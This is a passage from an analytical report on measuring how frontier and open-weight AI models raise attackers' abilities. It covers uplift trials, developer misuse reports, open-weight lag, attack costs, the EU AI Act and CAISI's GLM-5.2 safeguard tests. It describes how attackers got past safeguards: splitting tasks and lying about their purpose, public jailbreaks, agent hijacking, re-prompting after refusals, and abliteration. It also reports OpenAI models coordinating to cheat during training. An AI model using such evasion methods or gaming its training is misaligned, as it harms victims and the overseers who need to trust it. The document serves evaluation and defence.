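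The simplest reason is that a model can write a protocol almost entirely by itself, so participants only have to ask for it and recognise a reasonable answer. In a laboratory, they have to do the work themselves. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like. About 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine.

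The models also often gave wrong answers when people asked which genetic sequences and materials to use, and novices couldn't catch these mistakes. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but got them right about equally often. Over the course of the trial, people with AI came to think that it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

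A written protocol can also be judged feasible despite small errors that would ruin an experiment. The person in the laboratory has to get every stage right. In a hypothetical example, someone with a 60 percent chance of success at each of five stages has about an 8 percent chance of completing all five. Raising the chance at each stage to 70 percent increases the overall chance to about 17 percent. That roughly doubles the success rate, but most people still fail, and a trial of ordinary size could easily miss the change.

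The two studies also differed in other ways, including their participants and how they judged success, so the contrast between writing and doing may not explain the whole gap. AISI's findings on laboratory help are also more positive than the trial's. In AISI's internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier use and success at growing cells, though their estimate was imprecise. Neither team assigned people to use the model more or less, so heavier use may be a result of success as well as a cause, because someone whose experiment is going well has more reason to keep asking questions.

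The protocol result is good evidence that a model removes one bottleneck, the lack of a workable plan. The laboratory result suggests that novices in mid-2025 still faced other bottlenecks.

### A trial in cybersecurity

Cyberattacks don't require lab work, so AI might help novices more with them than with biological attacks. Aguirre and colleagues tested this for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Their 157 participants, at several skill levels, attempted three complete attack chains on test systems. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

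Most of the estimated gains in completing a chain were not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, so those chains provided almost no evidence about uplift. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with a technical background.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people enough basic skill or encouragement to carry on. With AI, a criminal who would have given up on the first evening might still be trying a month later. But the trial held the number of people attempting the task fixed. If AI mainly creates new attackers, a trial that measures only success per attempt will miss much of the effect.

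Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was significant. The comparison also covers only people who finished, and AI may change which people finish. If AI lets some weaker participants finish, but slowly, the AI group's average time goes up even though everyone in the group has benefited.

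The cyber trial suggests that physical work can't be the whole reason for the weak laboratory result. Novices in both fields struggled with long tasks that had many points of failure, and 2025 models did not reliably help them finish.

### How long the results last

The models tested in the trials were well behind the frontier by December 2026. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result to estimate the worst case at the frontier.

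A finding that a model helps attackers is more likely to hold for later models than a finding that it doesn't. If a 2025 model helped novices write a feasible protocol, a stronger model with similar access probably helps at least as much. But a stronger model may succeed where a 2025 model failed to help novices finish the laboratory work, particularly if the failure came from wrong answers about sequences and materials, which better models can fix. Better models are less likely to fix clumsy pipetting, although live video guidance or automated equipment might help with that too.

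The 2025 cybersecurity results are out of date. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network in most attempts, without human help. To attack with such a model, a novice needs access to it, a way past its safeguards and a target, but doesn't need to learn each step. The trial's finding that novices mostly couldn't finish a chain is therefore very weak evidence of what a novice could do with such a model.

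The baseline also changes, because freely available models are improving. A new trial would therefore need a group using the best of these models, as well as the internet group.

Active Site ran the laboratory trial, and its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, argues for repeating such studies regularly. But researchers can't run an eight-week trial for every release, and developers may replace a model before the results are out. One compromise is to run a short trial on the step that stopped most people last time, and a full one only if the short trial shows a large change. Researchers can also plan future trials knowing that the internet group's completion rate may be nearer 7 percent than 19.

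Evaluators should keep the model version fixed during a trial if they can. Hong and colleagues added new models as they came out, which is realistic, but it means their result is for a mix of models. Most of the work took place before GPT-5 became available.

### Agreeing on what "uplift" means

Different organisations mean different things by "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* found that RAND researchers used it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while AISI used it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant a change in performance from one model version to the next. Two reports could therefore both find "no significant uplift" when one compared people with and without AI and the other compared two models with no people involved.

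The US government is drafting common guidance on this subject. NIST announced the first public draft, SP 2400-801, on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's current term for AI in general. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027, and the draft's recommendations and terms may change after that. An assessor who follows the draft should therefore cite it by date and not treat it as a settled standard.

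In the meantime, a report can avoid most of the confusion by stating exactly how it measures uplift. In the hospital example, uplift could be the share of three-person teams that reach the backup servers within five days using the public product, minus the share that do so using the best open-weight model. Readers who prefer a different definition can at least see what this one includes.

### Records of real misuse

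Trial volunteers don't want to hurt anyone, so evidence about people who do comes largely from AI developers, which monitor their own services and publish some of what they find.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The victims included healthcare providers and emergency services. The same report described someone who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and seemed unable to build its harder parts without Claude. In November 2025, Anthropic described a campaign that used Claude to try to spy on about 30 targets, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers claimed to work for a cybersecurity firm and split the job into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Only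 a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the malicious users it had caught were mostly adding AI to familiar methods to work faster, and were not gaining new abilities. The FBI described simpler misuse in May 2025, when it warned that people were impersonating senior US officials with text messages and AI-generated voice messages.

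These reports show, as a trial can't, that criminals and state groups try to use commercial models for serious attacks, sometimes get past the safeguards, and harm real victims. But a case report has no comparison group. A state group with trained staff could probably have run its spying campaign by hand, so the 80 to 90 percent figure mostly measures labour saved. That saving could still matter if the group uses the time to attack more targets. The ransomware seller is better evidence that a model can make an attacker more capable, although a seller without Claude might have bought the missing parts from another criminal.

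The recorded cases are also a biased sample of all misuse. Suppose 100 careless attackers and 20 careful ones use a hosted model in a year, and the developer catches 50 of the careless ones and 1 of the careful ones. Careful attackers are then 2 percent of the recorded cases but 17 percent of all attackers, and they probably do the most damage. A developer that catches people early will also record many failed attacks, some of which would have succeeded without its intervention.

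Misuse of open-weight models hardly appears in developers' records, because nobody monitors a copy running on an attacker's own machine. Developers also choose which cases to publish, and may prefer those that make their monitoring look good. A rise in reported cases could come from more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

Even inside a developer's own systems, detection can depend on luck. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's models used shared infrastructure to coordinate their cheating during training. OpenAI discovered this only after it caused an outage.

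Reports of defensive use have the same weakness as reports of attacks. According to CSIS, Hugging Face used AI after the intrusion to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. The "days" figure is an estimate, since nobody also did the work without AI.

The number of recorded cases is therefore a poor estimate of the amount of misuse, and a lack of cases is weak evidence that a model is safe. The details of these cases are more useful, because evaluators can use them to check whether a trial resembles real attacks. The spying group got help by lying about its purpose and dividing up the work. A trial that leaves safeguards on should let participants do the same, or it will underestimate how much the public product helps someone who is willing to lie.

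## Judging the model's strategic significance

An uplift study measures how much a model helps one kind of attacker with one task. The same model is available to other attackers, and to defenders, companies and governments. Suppose testers playing the hospital criminals reach the backup servers more often with a model's help. An assessor still needs to know how many such groups could get the model, what each attempt would cost them, and how soon a model without safeguards will be just as good. The hospital's staff might also use the model to find weak points before criminals do.

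These questions concern the model's strategic significance, for which no standard scale exists. Assessors can use six indicators and measure each at least roughly.

| Indicator | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the frontier | Find the earliest leading model with similar scores and count the months between the two releases | The answer changes with the tests and the token limit |
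| Number and kind of users | Count active accounts, business customers and downloads, and find out who the users are | One skilled attacker can matter more than a million ordinary users |
| Cost per task | Divide total spending by the number of successes | Prices per token leave out failed attempts |
| Whether release can be undone | List what the developer can still do afterwards, such as banning users or withdrawing the model | Someone may steal a closed model's weights |
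| Value to defenders | Count the flaws that defenders fix with the model's help, and how long they take | A reported flaw may stay unfixed for months |
| Contribution to AI research | Compare researchers' progress with and without the model, and check whether they use its work | An impressive demonstration may have no practical use |

### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave the institute's first public estimate of this gap. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow cyber tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then compared the release dates of open and closed models with similar success rates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months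 before it. On the simulated company network "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

AISI concludes that leading open-weight models trail the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a gap of 6 to 10 months.

The new estimate overrates V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model for cyber tasks even when it came out, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on that test. AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls there lacks the skill for the next step or can't sustain a long operation.

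The gap has probably narrowed, but the evidence is limited. The old and new estimates overlap, and the new one comes from only two models. AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with the February models at all four levels of difficulty, but only 8 of the 70 tasks were at the expert level. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

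Other measures give similar answers. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier on Epoch's cyber index. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research, which measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, put the lag at about 5.7 months. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) used three new simulated networks with stronger security to compare a new open-weight model with a closed one from June.

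| Test | Open-weight model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Best available, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, "The Last Ones" | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, "The Last Ones" | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
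| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research's cyber tasks | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
| AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 months from release, 5 from the publication of its weights |

A lag in months doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind when it matched the frontier of February, but by then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever recorded, so GLM-5.2 was still far behind in ability.

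In Epoch AI's figures, the average lag of four months behind the frontier corresponded to 8 points on its index. At the long-run pace of about 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the frontier was probably rising unusually fast at the time. An assessor should report both the lag in months and the difference in scores, because the same lag means a larger difference when the frontier is rising faster.

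The lag also depends on when it is measured. It is smallest on the day a strong open-weight model comes out, then grows by a month every month until a better one replaces it. AISI measures from release date to release date, so its figures are close to the smallest lags.

### Time to prepare

Defenders can use the gap to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get an equally capable model without safeguards. Suppose a closed model is released that can break into the hospital's network. The hospital needs seven months to respond: one to get access to the model, two to test its systems and four to fix what it finds. It has three months to spare if an equally capable open-weight model appears ten months after the closed one, but is exposed for two months if the open-weight model appears after five.

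This works only for defenders who can access the closed model or who benefit from someone else's repairs. It also assumes that attackers can't use the closed model in the meantime, but some will find a jailbreak. The gap is therefore better understood as the longest time defenders can count on before the capability becomes available without restrictions.

In July, AISI did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Adding 4 to 7 months to April gives August to November 2026. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI found that it performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5, which AISI treats as the closed frontier of June. Neither model completed the hardest of the new networks. AISI says the gap has broadly held while the cyber capability of openly available models has risen.

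That is one case, but it suggests that defenders should plan for the usual gap even after an unusually large jump. It also shows how quickly a reassuring result can become outdated. As recently as July, UK AISI and CAISI had judged Kimi K3, the same developer's previous model, to be well behind the leading US models at cyberattacks.

The time is useful only if defenders use it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) of 8 July reported a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos, and signs that AI was finding flaws in large numbers. This is some evidence of value to defenders. But attackers also learn where to look from a published flaw, which stays dangerous on every machine whose owner hasn't installed the fix. A better measure would be the share of serious flaws that users fix before anyone exploits them.

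Open-weight models help defenders as well as attackers. AISI points out that an organisation can run one without sending any data to the model's developer. A hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records or network plans to an outside company could still use such a model to check its systems. An assessor who counts only the help to attackers will overstate the harm of releasing the model.

### What an attack costs

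AISI estimated the cost of a 100-million-token run on "The Last Ones" from the developers' advertised prices. It came to about $85 for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, so the real costs may differ.

It also compared costs on narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. Opus 4.5 cost about 71 times as much as V4-Pro per token but about 45 times as much per solved task, probably because V4-Pro needed more tokens to finish. By contrast, Opus 4.6 cost less than twice as much as GLM-5.2 per token but about two and a half times as much per solved task.

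Attackers also pay for their failures:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Suppose each attempt at an attack costs $1.19 with V4-Pro and works 1% of the time, while each attempt with Opus costs $85 and works half the time. A success then costs an average of $119 with V4-Pro and $170 with Opus. The weaker model is cheaper, but the stronger one is the better choice for the attacker if the 99 failures would alert the victim.

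Cheap tokens can also make up for some of the lag in capability. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex could handle 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. It also found that the length of tasks the best models can handle had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, using five times as many tokens lengthened the tasks GPT-5.3-Codex could handle by as much as about ten months of progress would. If an open-weight model gained as much from extra tokens, an attacker could more than make up for a lag of 5.7 months by spending more on each attempt.

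However, extra tokens won't help a model that is stuck. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 through the first 11 steps of "The Last Ones" and then stalled. The hospital criminals' $5,000 would buy 58 runs with Opus or more than 4,000 with V4-Pro, but the extra runs are useless if they all fail at the same step. Assessors should therefore compare models at equal spending as well as at equal token limits, and look at where the cheaper model fails.

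Kimi K3.1 Pro is highly capable and inexpensive to run. In *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, Faisal (2026) reports a cost of about $42 per successful run on AISI's new networks. One of these networks had real-time antivirus software on every machine, so the result is more relevant to real companies than success on an undefended network would be.

### Users and reversibility

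A capable model may have few users. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable model from a Chinese developer when Moonshot AI released it in November 2025. But CAISI found that, a month after release, it had only a tenth as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss.

Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users. A company may download a model once and serve it to a million customers, while an automated system may download the same files every day without anyone using them. For open-weight models, there may be no better measure, since their developers have no list of the people running them. Developers of hosted models can count active accounts, and an assessor should ask for those figures by type of customer.

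How much a model's number of users matters depends on the type of harm. If a model gives slightly bad medical advice, the total harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of users. If it could help a skilled group make a weapon, one user might be enough to cause the harm, so a low download count would not show that the risk is low.

It is easier to establish whether a release can be reversed. A developer can withdraw a closed model, but not an open-weight one that people have already downloaded. Downloaded copies keep their refusal training, but an attacker may be able to get past it without retraining the model. V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), and AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

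In the newsletter *Import AI 465*, Clark argues that most AI policy ideas assume a few companies control access to their models, and that openly releasing a model as strong as Kimi K3 breaks this assumption. Clark also expects such releases to have many good effects, including a boom in new businesses. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, so readers may want to discount the argument somewhat, but its factual premise is correct.

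Permanence has benefits too. A business that builds on an open-weight model knows that nobody can change it or switch it off, and some safety research needs access to the weights. An assessor therefore shouldn't treat irreversibility as a harm in itself, but it does make every other mistake harder to correct. A developer therefore needs stronger evidence before publishing weights than before opening a hosted service.

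### Contribution to AI research

A model that speeds up AI research has effects beyond its users, because it may lead to more capable models sooner. If developers of open-weight models benefit most, it could also shorten the time defenders have to prepare.

Clark describes two demonstrations of Kimi K3 that Moonshot AI has published. In one, the model wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for AI chips. On the tests it supported, the compiler matched or outperformed two widely used tools, Triton and torch.compile. In the other, Kimi K3 worked by itself for 48 hours and designed a chip to run a very small AI model.

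Clark calls these early signs and notes that Moonshot AI doesn't mention using either result in production. The results show that the model can do some of the work of AI research, but not that it makes research faster. To find out, an assessor could ask how long the same engineers would have taken without the model, and whether they kept what it produced.

A model can also contribute to research through distillation, in which a developer trains another model on its outputs to acquire some of its abilities cheaply. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to improve Kimi K3, according to The Decoder. This is still an allegation, and it comes from a government that competes with China in AI. If it is true, making Fable available helped a competitor catch up, and no test of Fable by itself would have revealed this effect.

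### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025, was an early attempt to look at several of these indicators together. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The difference was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more. One of the American models was also 35 percent cheaper on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

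The security results were worse for DeepSeek. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for its user. Agents built on R1-0528 followed the hidden instructions 12 times as often as those built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

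CAISI placed DeepSeek behind its American competitors in adoption but found that downloads of its models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025.

Together, these results show more about the models' significance than any one of them could alone. An agent that is easy to hijack endangers the people who use it, and that danger grows with every company that adopts it, so DeepSeek's models matter more than their trailing capability alone would suggest. The jailbreak result matters more to a business that wants to offer the model to customers than for judging what attackers could do, since a skilled attacker could retrain an open-weight model anyway.

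Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce, drew much broader conclusions when CAISI published the evaluation. He called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", said that "American AI dominates", and described relying on foreign AI as "dangerous and shortsighted". The results support the claim that DeepSeek was behind on most tests at that time, but not a conclusion about foreign AI in general, because every foreign model in the comparison came from DeepSeek.

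Less than a year later, however, AISI found DeepSeek V4-Pro far cheaper than the closed models in its comparison. The two cost findings don't contradict each other, since the models were different and AISI compared V4-Pro with Opus, not with the cheapest American model of similar ability. An assessor who reports that a model is cheap should always name the models it was compared with.

### The EU's test for systemic risk

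The European Union has written a version of this judgement into its AI Act, which puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, explains that the law regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, but general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

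A model falls into the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities, which developers and regulators assess with suitable tools such as benchmarks. The European Commission can also place a model in the category, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

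training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the threshold. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on the same data would take 6 × 10²⁴, which is below it.

The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its characteristics, but the Commission can reject the argument. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months.

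When the Commission makes its own decision, it considers seven criteria from Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training, or stand-ins such as training cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results and other evidence of capability, including autonomy, ability to learn new tasks and access to tools
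- impact on the EU's internal market through reach, which the law presumes if the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to the systemic-risk test, the 10²⁵ presumption or the seven criteria. The Commission can still update the thresholds and criteria as technology changes.

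Developers of models in this category must evaluate them, including with adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and other attacks. The law therefore requires both capability evidence and something close to prompt-level misuse testing. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

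Training computation is a convenient first filter because a developer knows it before anyone has tested the model. But it does not measure what the model can do. Better training methods or distillation may produce the same ability with less computation, and a model below the threshold can still cause serious harm. The Commission can itself designate models, a power meant to catch such cases.

The Annex's criteria cover reach and capability, but not the cost of using the model, its value to defenders or the reversibility of its release. Counting registered users also works better for hosted services than for downloads, because people who run an open-weight model at home don't register with anyone. An assessor who followed only the Annex could therefore underestimate a cheap, capable open-weight model. The law addresses open release elsewhere, by denying systemic-risk models the exemptions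 that other open-source models get.

### Capability is not risk

The most basic objection to judging a model by its capabilities is that a capability causes no harm until someone uses it successfully. Jackson and colleagues call capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves". A benchmark can show that a dangerous skill exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much damage would follow, so developers can't judge from benchmark results whether their safeguards are in proportion to the danger.

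Their answer is to model the path from capability to harm. In one approach, analysts choose a scenario and estimate how often attackers try, how likely each attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers:

expected yearly damage = attempts × success rate × damage per success

Suppose that without the model, attackers make 200 attempts a year, 5 percent succeed, and each success causes $2 million of damage. Expected damage is then $20 million a year. If the model raises the success rate to 8 percent and, because it is cheap and easy to get, raises the number of attempts to 300, expected damage rises to $48 million. If defenders use the same model well enough to bring the success rate down to 6 percent, expected damage falls to $36 million. A capability test provides evidence mainly about the success rate. The model's cost and reach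 affect the number of attempts, and its value to defenders can offset part of the increase in damage.

In a fuller risk model, experts give a range for each number and estimate how that number changes with the AI model's benchmark scores. A computer then draws values from these ranges many times to produce a range of possible damage. Another approach uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects and each effect has a probability for every combination of its causes. Analysts can update the network when new evidence arrives. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of causes. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations. A standard network also can't represent a loop, such as attackers changing their methods in response to a new defence.

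These methods also have serious problems. Most current risk models assume that their estimates are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For example, if an attack has five independent steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, about 3 percent of attacks succeed. But if the same skill decides all five steps, so that an attacker passes either all of them or none, half of attacks succeed.

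The objection is correct, and an assessor shouldn't call a high capability score a high risk without explaining how the harm would happen. But risk models still depend on capability results, because experts struggle to make estimates without data. When a decision can't wait for a full risk model, the six indicators at least show which parts of the risk calculation a new AI model is likely to change.

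### Other objections

"Strategic significance" is also a loose term. Nobody has agreed how to weigh months of lag against number of users, so two careful assessors could reach different judgments from the same evidence. Jackson and colleagues make a similar complaint about the more established term "meaningful uplift", which developers use in their safety thresholds without saying how much uplift is meaningful.

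Combining the indicators into one score would hide disagreement among them. A model with few users and an irreversible release might get the same total as one with many users and an easy recall, although they call for different decisions. It is better to report each indicator separately and then make a claim specific enough for readers to dispute and later check. For example, an assessor might write that a criminal group with $5,000 will probably be able to attack a mid-sized hospital without skilled help by next June, and that most such hospitals won't be ready.

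Evaluators may also favour their own country. The US government has told CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and "adversary" AI systems, and CAISI also works to advance American leadership in AI. These aims could affect which models it tests and what it looks for, though they don't make its measurements false. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. It reported no matching test for misleading claims that favour the US government.

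Readers can separate the measurements from the press statement and look for results from someone with different interests. Open-weight models make such results easier to get, since anyone with enough computing power can repeat a test on the same weights. Later results from the UK's AISI and from Epoch AI, a private organisation, fit CAISI's finding that Chinese models trailed in cyber capability. Epoch AI's results are the more useful check because the British government has interests of its own and is a close ally of the United States.

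Finally, a general score can lead people to underestimate or overestimate a specialised danger. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and GPT-5 scored 89.8 percent. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, CAISI measured 40.0 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking and 73.5 percent for GPT-5. Someone who saw only the MMLU-Pro scores would have greatly overestimated Kimi K2 Thinking's value to a hacker. The Decoder describes a similar mismatch in Kimi K3 and suggests that distillation might explain it, if Moonshot AI trained mostly on another model's answers about general knowledge and programming. Clark suspects that its developers tuned it to popular benchmarks.

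It would be worse to make the opposite mistake and overlook a dangerous specialized model because its general score is low. The EU's test might also miss such a model, since one trained only on genomes might not count as general-purpose.

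## Reading the two sets of results together

After measuring what a model can do and how often it complies, an assessor still has to combine the two results into one judgement. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is a useful example because CAISI ran both kinds of test on the same model and published the settings. Z.ai, a Beijing-based company, released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed the assessment on 8 July.

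### What GLM-5.2 can do

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Newer closed models did better, by margins that depended heavily on the test.

| Test (scores in percent) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
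| CTF-Archive Diamond (capture the flag) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| FrontierScience (science olympiad problems) | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

GLM-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.8 on GPQA, but got little more than half of Opus 4.8's score on ExploitBench. Z.ai placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability in its announcement. However, GLM-5.2 scored well below even Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote itself and that had not leaked into training data.

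In their later assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI gave GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 24 percent instead of 21.4, and did not explain the change. The earlier score, from July, had a standard error of 0.9 points. If the later one was about as uncertain, the two differ by roughly two standard errors, which could be due to chance or a change in the set-up. The difference is small compared with the gap to the closed models, but it matters when comparing models with similar scores. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, and it is safer to compare that with GLM-5.2's score from the same assessment, which gives a lead of 8 points, than with the older score, which gives nearly 11.

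### What GLM-5.2 refuses

For the prompt-level test in cybersecurity, CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage or getting past a victim's defences. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI also counted how many of the keywords expected in a useful answer each reply contained. The best jailbreak tended to lower that count, so at least in this case it did make the answers worse.

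CAISI then gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks and counted how many messages it completed before refusing, up to 300 per task. The model never refused. With only ten tasks, this result is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 26 percent, but it is very different from the result for the 30 requests.

The most likely explanation is that the 30 requests stated a bad purpose and the exploit tasks did not. CAISI concludes that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with cyberattacks unless the request is overtly malicious. A real attacker has no reason to state a bad purpose, so the exploit tasks are probably closer to how an attacker would use the model. But security researchers build exploits too, so the lack of refusals doesn't prove that Z.ai was careless.

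Averaging the two results would be misleading. If the model had complied with 3 of the 30 requests, adding the ten exploit tasks, all of which it completed, would bring the total to 13 out of 40, or about 33 percent. That figure greatly overstates how often the model would help someone who states a malicious purpose and greatly understates how often it would help someone who hides one.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but much more often, and in more detail, than the American ones. CAISI scored the responses for compliance and detail, but not accuracy. Its capability tests included general science but no dangerous biology. The biology results therefore show that GLM-5.2's safeguards are weaker than those of the American models, but not how much its answers would help an attacker.

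CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 against agent hijacking. None of the public attacks it tried succeeded, and the model withstood automated attacks better than other open-weight models, though not as well as the American closed models. This resistance helps protect people who use GLM-5.2 as an agent, but it doesn't affect whether a criminal can use the model, so an assessor shouldn't count it in the model's favour when judging misuse.

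### Safeguards on and off

The two halves of the assessment used different versions of the closed models.

| Part of the assessment | Closed models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Refusal training on, system-level safeguards off | Refusal training on, no system-level safeguards |
| Refusal and hijacking tests | Refusal training and system-level safeguards on, as in the public product | Refusal training on, no system-level safeguards |

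The version of Mythos Preview that scored 57.2 percent on ExploitBench is therefore one that ordinary customers can't use, while anyone can download the version of GLM-5.2 that scored 21.4 percent. A criminal who can't get past the classifiers on a closed model may do better with the weaker open one.

The settings also affect the comparison of skill. Refusals may have lowered the closed models' capability scores a little, but they probably barely lowered GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench, since the model refused none of the ten tasks CAISI checked. If so, the real difference in skill is somewhat larger than the difference in scores.

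CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the downloaded weights. It warns that testing the model through Z.ai's service, or another company's, might give different results, especially on safeguards.

### Why prompt tests give only a lower bound

CAISI describes its safeguard results for open-weight models as a lower bound, because they measure how easily someone can misuse a model through prompts alone. An attacker who has the weights can also change them, for example through abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edits the weights to suppress it.

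Suppose jailbreaks get help with 10 percent of malicious requests, and an altered copy of the model helps with 95 percent. The attacker will use the altered copy, so 95 percent is the relevant figure. Sending another 3,000 prompts to the original model would measure the 10 percent more precisely but would not help testers estimate the 95 percent.

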